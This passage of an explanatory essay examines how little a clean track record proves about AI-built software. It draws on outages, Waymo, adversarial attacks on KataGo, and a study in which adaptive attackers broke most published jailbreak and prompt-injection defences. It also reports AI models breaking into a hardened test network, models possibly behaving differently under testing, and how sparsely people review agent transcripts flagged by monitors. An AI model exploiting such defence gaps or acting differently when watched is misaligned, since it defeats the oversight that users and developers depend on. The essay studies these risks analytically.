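A much longer record did not prevent Microsoft's outage either. According to a memo described in Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*, Lamanna said the affected component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Microsoft had evidently accepted some failures during those years, most of which came before the July change.

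High load and reduced capacity had also coincided before. *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption* (Hill, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed a 22 January 2026 outage to "elevated service load" and "temporary capacity constraints" during maintenance. The two outages may have had different underlying faults, but the earlier one was a reason to test high load with reduced capacity more thoroughly.

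### The San Francisco power cut

Load can overwhelm people as well as computers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service. These cars rely on trained models, so they are again a different kind of system from AI-written software.

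Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation that this is the safest choice. Waymo introduced these checks when it had fewer cars, and they worked during smaller power cuts. During a larger one, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

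Waiting times can rise suddenly when volume grows. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute. If 19 arrive each minute, most cars will get an answer fairly soon. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. This delay results from a rise in requests of less than a third, even though every answer may still be correct.

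Waymo says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. It does not say how many crossings went badly, so the figure gives no failure rate. Even a low rate would not be enough to judge by, because a car stuck in an intersection also affects the vehicles behind it. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers might therefore have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately. A record of how well individual cars handle dark traffic lights contains little information about this problem.

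### What testing can find in advance

The company can discover some effects of growth with very little work. If the billing service allows only six digits for invoice numbers, it will run out after 999,999. That would have taken more than eight years at the old volume, but at the new volume it will take about four weeks. An engineer can find the fault in a minute by setting the counter to 999,999 and issuing two more invoices.

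The duplicate numbers are almost as easy to find, because a test can make them more frequent. If the company replays a month's million orders in a single day, the orders arrive 30 times as close together, and the expected number of duplicates rises from 390 to about 11,600. The engineers do have to look for duplicates, because a test that only checks whether the service stays up would miss them all.

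The company has little excuse for skipping such a test. A million invoices a month averages one every 2.6 seconds, which an ordinary computer can easily simulate, although the busiest hour may be far above that rate. Testing was harder for Microsoft because a second copy of a worldwide network would be expensive to build. Smaller tests can reveal a fault inside one server but may miss how failures spread between regions.

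Microsoft could still have found the July defect with a test that used its newest machines, included the Teams traffic and left some servers switched off, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Even with only 20 conditions that might matter, there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them. Engineers may not need to test every combination, because they can make many conditions bad at once and see whether the service keeps working. That works if the conditions' effects simply add up, but it can fail when one condition hides the effect of another, as the weaker machines hid the lock problem.

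It also helps to keep raising the load until the service breaks, because engineers then learn where the limit is, whether one failure leads to others, and whether the service can restart with a queue of requests waiting. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026), Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway into smaller failure zones and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure. Mint reports that Microsoft is also working on load shedding, which means turning some requests away so that the servers can handle the rest. The billing company could similarly hold back orders when the service is too busy, since a late invoice usually does less harm than a wrong one.

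These tests depend on someone thinking of the right emergency. Waymo could have estimated how many cars would request help in a citywide power cut and compared this with the number of people available to answer. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, block roads and cut the cars' connection to the people who help them, so even a perfect power-cut test would leave much of the response to an earthquake untested.

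## What does the record say about attackers?

The third change the company faces is the fraudster. Suppose the billing service deducts a discount twice when a customer uses a discount code, pays in instalments and has the order sent abroad. If each of these independently occurs in 1% of orders, all three occur together in one order in a million. The service then has a 94% chance of issuing 60,000 invoices without making the mistake.

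Once a fraudster has found the combination, he can choose all three options every time he orders. If the order form offers 20 options, a simple program that tried one set of three every ten seconds would get through all 1,140 sets in just over three hours. If he then places ten such orders a month, they make up a thousandth of the company's invoices, and every one of them is wrong. The error rate is therefore at least 1 in 1,000, which is 20 times the upper bound of 1 in 20,000, although the rest of the business has not changed.

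The company is also unlikely to find out when the service undercharges the fraudster. Some honest customers will mention an undercharge, but he never will, so the company can't conclude from any number of invoices without a complaint that the service rarely undercharges him.

### Ordinary and worst-case performance

A system's ordinary performance is its average over the inputs it usually receives, weighted by how often each arrives. Its worst-case performance is how it handles the most damaging input anyone could send, however rare that input normally is. The earlier formula for a new mix, Σ w′ᵢpᵢ, measures ordinary performance. The fraudster chooses the weights for his own orders, so he cares only about the largest p.

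Ordinary code usually handles the same order the same way every time, so the largest p is 100% if the service contains even one fault that the fraudster can reach and profit from, and zero if it contains none. Most sizeable programs contain at least one, so it is more useful to ask how much work it would take to find such a fault and how much the fault would be worth to whoever found it. The 60,000 invoices provide little evidence about either, because nobody who placed those orders was looking for a fault.

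### The Go program with a blind spot

Researchers have measured the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance in the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, is a trained model, not AI-written code. It plays far better than any human, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During training, the second program could look up which moves the copy favoured in any position, but it had no access to the numbers inside the model.

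Training the new program took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that a single move would take a good home computer more than an hour. Yet the program loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

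One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in three years of public use. KataGo had trained by playing against itself, and its opponents had presumably been trying to play well.

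KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. After further training, the attacker used a slight variation on the same trick to win 47% of its games against that version at a much deeper search setting.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extensive attempt to fix the problem. KataGo went through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, beat it 81% of the time with KataGo at a superhuman setting. Another version with a different kind of neural network also lost to the ring attack, as did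 later versions from KataGo's developer. Human players see little difference between these variations of the attack and can easily learn to defend against them all.

The failed repairs are less relevant to AI-built systems than the original discovery is, because an engineer who finds the rule that deducts the discount twice can correct it for every order with that combination, whereas nobody can directly correct how KataGo handles rings. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Even so, KataGo's years of superb performance against opponents who played normally were poor evidence of how it would perform against one who played badly on purpose.

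### Defences that had passed their tests

KataGo's developer had not designed it to withstand this kind of attack. By contrast, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models that had been designed to stop attackers and tested against attacks. Some were against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get answers that the model's maker forbids. Others were against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, so that the model acts for the attacker and not its user.

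Most of these defences had excellent results in their designers' tests. Those tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that were not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which check whether an attempt has succeeded, adjust it and try again. They chose a method to suit each defence, and also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

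The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against one defence, which trains the model to ignore hidden instructions, the success rate was 2% with the standard list and 96% with an adaptive attack. Against two others, which change how the user's request appears to the model, the rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. The most resistant of four filters meant to detect malicious text failed 71% of the time. In a selected set of tests, the human competitors together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

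The original low figures may have been correct, since an attack success rate of 2% can accurately measure how often the attacks on a particular list succeed. But it is a mistake to apply that rate to attackers who have read about the defence and can try something that isn't on the list. If the billing company's engineers test the service against 200 known frauds and it blocks 196 of them, they learn how well it blocks those frauds, but they can't conclude that the next fraudster has a 2% chance of success.

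The study gave its attackers plenty of computing power and, when they attacked filters, let them see how confident each filter was. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not what resources that would take, and they say that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. The researchers also had little reason to exaggerate, since several of them work for Google DeepMind and one of the filters they defeated was Google's own.

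### When attackers get better tools

The adaptive attackers adjusted to a defence within a single experiment. Over months and years, attackers also get better tools, so a system can become easier to break into even if its code and customers stay the same.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave a new model the code of old, human-written programs and asked it, in effect, to find a security flaw. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The flaw appears only when an incoming message contains a number far outside the normal range, so decades of legitimate traffic would never have triggered it.

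The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices, and the numbering goes wrong if a single frame has 65,536 of them. Real videos use a handful. The flaw closely resembles the one in Daniels and Tudor's invented program, which fails when its count passes 65,535. Researchers had spent years testing FFmpeg with millions of randomly generated files without exposing the flaw. Carlini and colleagues do not consider this flaw critical, since it would be hard to use for anything worse than a crash.

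These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the announcement as "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws, but developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws when it published, so it withheld the details of the rest. It hired outside experts to review 198 of the reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg examples are easier to trust because Anthropic explained those flaws in detail.

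The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure how fast such abilities are growing. It gives AI models self-contained tasks, such as finding and using a weakness in a program, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and two models released in the spring exceeded that trend. A separate study by Lyptus Research put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

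With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows about 2.4-fold while the billing company collects its six-month record, and nearly sixfold in a year. But the trend is uncertain, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. AISI's tasks also cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

In December 2026, AISI reported a more realistic test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, so the network would have looked secure to anyone judging it by that record. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed.

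Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. These limits matter less for comparing the models, since Sol presumably had the same advantages.

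The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A small company may have escaped attack so far because it wasn't worth an expert's time, but it might be worth attacking for $168. OpenAI can make the versions it sells refuse such requests, but the ability spreads to other models. AISI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on its cyber tests. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which said in June that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years".

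Defenders can use the same tools, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier programs that search for flaws automatically. But a company benefits only if it runs the tools on its own software and fixes the flaws they find.

### The Lovable databases

The flaw in more than 170 Lovable apps, mentioned earlier, shows that an AI-built system can work well for its owner while exposing its data to strangers. Lovable apps run mainly in the visitor's browser and send requests straight to a database, so the database needs rules about which rows each person may read or change. As Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757*, the default rules were often too weak, which let someone who had never logged in bypass the app's screens and query the database directly.

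An ordinary customer uses the screens, which request only that customer's own information. A thousand customers could therefore use the app every day without meeting the flaw. An attacker could meet it on his first attempt, and he could do more than read. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* lists email addresses, phone numbers and payment records among the data that tests retrieved, and says attackers could also have changed an app's payment settings. (Superblocks sells software for building apps, so it may gain from a competitor's embarrassment.)

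Palmer dates the discovery to 20 March 2025 in his *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025). The public record of the flaw, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Lovable has a point, because only the owner knows who should see what. But people use such a platform because they don't want to write software, and many would not know that a database needs these rules. It would have been safer to refuse every request by default until the owner allowed it, though some apps would have failed in ways their owners noticed immediately.

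Suppose an owner had run such an app for a year without a known breach. An assessment from June 2025, listed by GCVE (2025), records a demonstrated attack but none by criminals. The lack of recorded criminal attacks could mean that no criminal tried, or that nobody noticed. Copying data leaves the original in place, so the owner might never find out.

A short calculation shows how much the quiet year is worth. Let θ be the owner's confidence beforehand that the app is secure, a the chance that someone attacks it during the year, and d the chance that the owner learns of a successful attack. If every attack on an insecure app succeeds, then after a year without a known breach:

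confidence = θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ad)]

For an owner who starts at 50%, the result depends almost entirely on a and d:

| Chance that someone attacks | Chance that the owner would find out | Confidence after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% |

The formula doesn't include the number of ordinary customers, so popularity matters only if it attracts attackers or makes the owner more likely to catch them. An owner can't count on being too obscure to attack, because according to the June assessment, attackers could automate the exploitation of this flaw, so one program might check thousands of apps. Models often failed Veracode's security tests, so an owner whose code nobody has reviewed shouldn't start out very confident that it is secure.

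### A record built to earn trust

The Lovable flaw appears to have been an accident, but in the XZ Utils case a person deliberately built a good record to misuse the trust it earned. XZ Utils is a set of human-written programs for compressing data, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a diligent, effective contributor to the project. The maintainers eventually gave Tan the power to change the code directly, and Tan used it to install a well-hidden backdoor, a secret way into a computer.

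The backdoor was in a part of XZ that some Linux systems load into the program that handles remote logins. It stayed inactive until it received secret commands at the start of a login session, so someone logging in normally would have had no reason to suspect it. TechTarget reports that another account, "Jigar Kumar", pressed the project in 2022 to accept Tan's work and appoint another maintainer. Kumar may have been Tan's accomplice or Tan under another name. By early January 2023, Tan was merging code without anyone else's help.

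The malicious versions came out in February 2024, and Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed them a few weeks later. According to Duo, he found the backdoor by accident. If he hadn't, Tan's record might have kept growing.

A record of good work is evidence against an explanation only if that explanation makes good work less likely. Two years of sound changes are strong evidence that a contributor is competent, because an incompetent one would probably have made obvious mistakes. They are no evidence that the contributor is honest if an infiltrator would have done the same work. They can even slightly raise the chance that the contributor is an infiltrator. If one new volunteer in 10,000 is an infiltrator, every infiltrator works diligently for two years, and only a fifth of honest volunteers stay that long, then about one in 2,000 of those who stay is an infiltrator. That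 chance is still small, and it would be absurd to distrust people for working hard.

The billing company could face the same problem if it lets customers with a good payment history order on credit. A fraudster can pay six small invoices promptly, then place a large order that he never intends to pay for. Coding agents raise a related concern, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An infiltrator also chooses where to put the fault, so checking a sample is less likely to reveal it than to reveal an accidental one.

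### How much long exposure proves

Years of exposure to real attackers make a system more expensive to attack, even if they don't remove the last flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that people have audited the major operating systems and browsers so often that almost all the trivial flaws are gone. Finding the serious flaw in OpenBSD took a new model and a search of a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. In many untested web services, an amateur might find a serious flaw at no cost. The added expense may be enough to protect a company whose data are worth less to a thief than the search would cost.

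The company can put a rough figure on this by applying the rule of three to attacks instead of invoices. If 30 capable people have each tried to break into the service and failed, the chance that the next such person succeeds is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the company would have learned of any success. The 60,000 ordinary invoices do not count towards the 30. Attempts that all use the same method should not be counted separately, because if one misses a fault, the others will probably miss it too. For example, the millions of random files fed to FFmpeg were closer to one persistent attacker than to millions of different ones.

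Hired testers provide better evidence than a quiet year. They are certain to attack and have good reason to report what they find, so a and d in the earlier formula are close to 100%. But the 10% applies only to people with the same skills and tools as the 30. Zero Energy had withstood every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score against the newer models was still zero.

Attacks may also become more frequent. If the number of serious attempts on a system doubles every year because they keep getting cheaper, there will be about as many attempts next year as in all previous years combined. The formula for another clean period, with attempts in place of hours, then gives the system roughly an even chance of getting through the year, or about 71% under the less pessimistic assumption described earlier. The result is almost the same whether the system has been online for five years or 27, because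 most of the attempts were recent in either case. The doubling is only an assumption, since AISI measures how difficult a task AI models can complete, not how many attacks people carry out. The calculation also assumes that next year's attackers will be no more skilled than last year's, which is probably too optimistic.

Exposure to attackers, like any other record, is evidence only about code that has stayed the same. Attackers and auditors had 27 years to examine the flawed feature in OpenBSD, but when a coding agent updates a service every week, they have at most a week to examine its newest code.

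## Can spot checks take the place of full verification?

Both records are weak evidence about new code, new customers and new attackers, but the company can also check the service's work directly. Suppose 5 of this month's 10,000 invoices are wrong, an error rate of 1 in 2,000. That rate is consistent with the clean record if customers report only one error in ten. A clerk picks 200 invoices at random, recalculates them and accepts the rest without checking them.

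Each wrong invoice has a 2% chance of landing in the sample, so the chance that the clerk misses all five is about 0.98^5, or 90%. That leaves a 10% chance of finding even one. If the clerk checks a fraction f of the invoices and D of them are wrong, then:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^D

The clerk would have to check about 4,500 invoices to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, and about 9,900 to have the same chance of finding all five, which is practically full verification.

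### Common errors and expensive ones

The same 200 checks are very good at catching a common error. If the service leaves the delivery charge off 5% of invoices, the sample will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 30,000. If a clerk finds ten, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. That range is wide, but it's enough to show that the service needs repair.

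The precision depends mainly on how many invoices the clerk checks, not on their share of the total. If the company grows to 1,000,000 invoices a month and 1 in 2,000 is still wrong, checking about 6,000 invoices, or 0.6%, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But the clerk would find only about three of the 500 errors, and the rest would go out to customers unless someone worked out what the three had in common. With software this is often possible, because an engineer who finds the faulty rule can search for every other invoice it affected.

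Sampling is much worse at measuring rare, expensive errors. Suppose one fault overcharges 500 customers by $2 each, or $1,000 in total, and another bills a single customer $100,000 instead of $100. The clerk will almost certainly find the first fault and has a 2% chance of finding the second. If the clerk estimates the month's total error by multiplying the errors in the sample by 50, the estimate will usually be about $1,000, when the true figure is about $101,000. If the sample includes the $100,000 invoice, the estimate will be about $5 million.

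### Reviewers who miss errors

These calculations assume that the clerk notices every error in the sample. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, drop this assumption. They were looking for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as a test that accidentally gives away its own answers. To find them, they reviewed transcripts, which are complete records of what an agent did. If a share p of transcripts contain a flaw, and a reviewer notices a share s of the flaws (the reviewer's *sensitivity*), each review finds one with probability p × s. The number of clean reviews needed for 95% confidence that p is below a given limit is therefore:

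n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p × s)

For a limit of 5%, a perfect reviewer needs 59 clean reviews, and a reviewer who misses half the flaws needs 119. The calculation assumes that someone confirms every reported flaw, so false alarms don't count. The paper also gives 99 and 199 for a limit of 2.5%, but those figures match a limit of 3%. For 2.5%, the formula gives 119 and 239.

Mohl and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of two AI models they used as reviewers. It ranged from 93%, for one model looking for questions an agent could guess, to 17%, for the other looking for broken tools. A reviewer with 93% sensitivity would need 63 clean reviews, and one with 17% would need 351. The 17% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on ten confirmed cases. But the model that scored 93% on guessable questions found only 25% of the flaws in how tests specified the answer format, so a reviewer that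 is good at finding one kind of error may be poor at finding another.

The billing company would struggle to measure its clerk's sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed flaws for a useful estimate. With one error in every 2,000 invoices, the company would have to check 200,000 invoices perfectly to collect 100 real errors. It could plant errors instead and count how many the clerk finds, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

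Some faults may be impossible to detect with the check being used. If the clerk checks yen invoices with a spreadsheet that also wrongly assumes two decimal places, no number of checks will reveal the mistake. Full verification has the same weakness, since a clerk who misses half the errors will still miss half when checking all 10,000 invoices.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a delivery. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a fixed number of items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are faulty. The billing company could hold back each month's invoices, check 200 at random, and release the batch only if all 200 are right. If the clerk finds an error, the company checks and corrects the whole batch:

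| Wrong invoices among 10,000 | Chance that the batch passes | Wrong invoices sent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 36% | 18 |
| 150 | 5% | 7 |
| 500 | 0.003% | 0.02 |

The plan hardly reduces the number of wrong invoices sent out when a batch contains only five, but it stops nearly all of them when there are 500, because such a batch almost never passes. The worst case is a batch with about 50 wrong invoices, and even then the company sends out only 18 of them on average.

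This limit of 18 holds even if the error rate changes every month, because the company draws a new sample from each batch. If it relied on the service's record, it would have to assume that this month resembles the last. A change in the tax rate that made half the invoices wrong would almost certainly stop the batch, provided the clerk knew the new rate.

The limit holds only if the clerk finds every error. If the clerk misses half, a full check of a batch with 500 wrong invoices still leaves 250. The plan can also take a lot of time. At three minutes an invoice, the sample takes ten hours but a full check takes 500, and a company with 50 errors a month would need a full check in most months.

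Acceptance sampling works less well for code changes than for invoices because a company has far fewer code changes. If one of the agent's 60 changes is faulty and an engineer reads three at random, the engineer has a 5% chance of reading the faulty one. Rejecting all 60 because of one bad change would also make little sense if the other 59 were unrelated to it.

### Checking where errors are likely

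The five wrong invoices might be the month's only five in yen. A random sample of 200 would have a 10% chance of including any of them, but a clerk who checked one invoice in each currency would certainly find the fault. Because ordinary code usually makes the same mistake every time, checking one invoice of each type can reveal faults that affect the whole type.

Sampling by risk applies the same idea less rigidly. Suppose the clerk still has time for 200 checks and spends 150 on the 200 foreign invoices and 50 on the other 9,800. If four of the five errors are in foreign invoices, the chance of finding at least one rises from 10% to more than 99%. If all five are in home-currency invoices, the chance falls to under 3%. The method works well if the company knows roughly where its faults are, but the company can be wrong about that, as Ariane's engineers were even after thinking carefully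 about which numbers could cause trouble.

A company that samples this way has to correct for it when it estimates the overall error rate. Each foreign invoice the clerk checks represents 1.3 invoices, while each home invoice represents 196. Three errors among the foreign invoices therefore give an estimate of about four for the month. Treating the 200 checks as an ordinary random sample would give an estimate of 150. Mohl and colleagues made this correction because they had deliberately reviewed a larger share of the transcripts their AI reviewers had flagged than of the rest.

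A reviewer can sort work by how confident the AI is instead of by type. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, had four AI models do six kinds of financial paperwork, such as checking whether a closing balance agreed with a list of transactions. The aim was to leave errors in no more than 1% of the answers. When the models had to cite their sources and state their confidence, a person who reviewed the least confident answers first would have to check 49% of all answers on average. This met the target for 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. Ahuja concludes that a person would have to check everything if the models didn't state their confidence.

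That conclusion is too strong. The models made practically no mistakes when they copied fixed details out of documents, and about 300 random checks that found no errors could have shown that the error rate was below 1%. When the models summarised real company filings, their stated confidence was barely better than a coin toss at separating right claims from wrong ones. Ahuja, an independent researcher, also tested AI models answering questions, not software they had written, and a billing program normally states no confidence in its output.

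Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use human checks to test an AI's confidence before relying on it. One AI model answers a question, a second scores the answer, and the company releases answers that score above a threshold. To set that threshold, human experts first check a sample of the answers that would be released. The method then picks the threshold that releases the most answers while the sample still shows that the error rate is low enough.

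A higher threshold doesn't always mean fewer errors, so the experts' checks are essential. Comparing many thresholds requires more checks, since a bad threshold may pass by luck. To show that a single threshold keeps errors below 5%, with a 5% risk of being wrong, a company needs 59 checks that find no errors. If it compares 20 thresholds and divides that risk equally among them, each threshold needs 117 such checks.

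In a test on questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24% as experts checked more of them. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well within the 5% limit. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. With the better method, experts still had to handle three quarters of the questions.

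### When someone is hiding the errors

Sampling by risk can help a fraudster who learns the rules. If the clerk checks every order above $1,000, the fraudster will place orders for $999. If the clerk always checks the first 200 invoices of the month, the fraudster will wait until 200 have come in before submitting his own.

Game theorists call this an *inspection game*, in which an inspector can't check everything and an opponent chooses where to cheat. If the clerk picks 200 of the 10,000 invoices at random, each of the fraudster's orders has a 2% chance of being checked, whatever he does. A fixed choice of 200 can't guarantee this, because a fraudster who knows which invoices will be checked can avoid them.

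The clerk does not have to check every type of order equally often. Suppose the fraudster gains v from an error that nobody catches and loses F if the clerk catches him, perhaps because the company closes his account and recovers what he owes. If the clerk checks his order with probability c and always notices the error, cheating stops paying when:

c > v / (v + F)

If he stands to lose $900, a $100 fraud stops paying when the clerk checks more than 10% of such orders. Deterring a $1,000 fraud requires checking 53%. The company should therefore check large orders more often, but still check some small ones. If the clerk notices only half the errors, the required rates double, and even checking every large order wouldn't deter the $1,000 fraud.

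The company could publish these rates, as long as nobody can predict which invoices the clerk will pick. It should draw the sample after the invoices are final, using random numbers that neither customers nor the coding agent can see. Code reviews should be unpredictable too. If an engineer reads only the changes to security files, someone like Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor in XZ Utils, has a reason to hide a backdoor somewhere else.

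Random checks are good at catching people who cheat repeatedly. If ten orders a month are fraudulent and the clerk checks a random 2% of all orders, the chance of checking at least one fraudulent order is 18% in the first month and 91% within a year. But someone who needs to succeed only once, such as an infiltrator with a backdoor, will usually escape.

### When checking stops paying

Honest errors are not placed to avoid the clerk's checks, so the company can ask when they become too rare to be worth looking for. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of a person who checks drafts written by an AI. A share q of the drafts contain a fault, which takes κ minutes on average to find. A fault takes R minutes to repair before the draft goes out, or c minutes to deal with afterwards.

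In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding a fault is about q/κ, and each fault found saves c − R minutes. That minute is therefore worth spending only if it saves more than a minute on average, which means that q is above:

q† = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Checking then saves time only if more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty.

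But checking whether the error rate is below this figure takes about 3/q† clean audits by the rule of three, or 352 in the example. The audits must be thorough and cover the same kind of work.

Together, the two formulas show why serious errors are a problem for the billing company. Suppose the clerk needs two minutes on average to find an error. If an ordinary wrong invoice takes up an extra hour once it has gone out, the break-even rate is 1 in 30, and about 90 clean audits are enough to justify not checking every invoice. If a thousandfold overcharge takes up an extra 1,000 hours, the break-even rate for that error is 1 in 30,000, and it would take about 90,000 clean audits to show that such errors are rarer than that. The company would have to check every invoice for nine months before it could justify stopping.

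For work that still needs checking, the best time to spend checking each draft is κ × ln(q/q†). With Lijo's figures, this is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are faulty and about 4 minutes when 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with a fault. Within this range, a better AI saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the number of errors that reach customers.

Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If at least 8.5% of the drafts are faulty, a reviewer who thinks they are ten times as reliable as they are saves about 12 minutes on each one but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra faults. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake loses only 7 minutes.

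#### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer received short briefs containing nine figures from company filings and could look up the source of each figure. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore save time overall if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

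In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs each contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. When he told the reviewer the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the briefs, and 9 of the 12 errors reached the client, affecting 22.5% of the briefs. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of trouble.

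A warning did not help much. When Lijo also told the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified, 7 errors still got through. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the AI described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing. In all three versions of the test, it corrected every error whose source it looked up, so the false record reduced how often it checked sources but not how carefully.

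The reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts that it would spend gradually less time checking as the stated error rate fell. It had only nine figures to check, so a full check caught every error, but in the model some errors always remain.

The experiment was small. Lijo is an independent researcher who works on an AI product and had substantial help from Claude with the paper. The reviewer was also a Claude model following the costs in its instructions, so the result is a warning about how companies set up AI reviewers, not proof that all reviewers act this way. The underlying model assumes that each draft has at most one fault, repairs always work and there are no false alarms. It also considers only average costs, so it doesn't suit a company that a single error could bankrupt.

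### How much AI companies check

AI companies rely heavily on selective checks of their own agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity at Anthropic, or possibly half that. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, and want governments to make companies disclose more about such reviews.

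Anthropic has not published this percentage, so Pistillo and colleagues derived it from other figures. Anthropic's AI monitors read agents' transcripts and flag suspicious behaviour. The company says they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them, which is 0.00005% to 0.0001%.

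The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and only reviews by people who look for harmful behaviour. It leaves out engineers who supervise an agent or read its code as part of their own work, so it does not mean that people read only one in a million lines of AI-written code.

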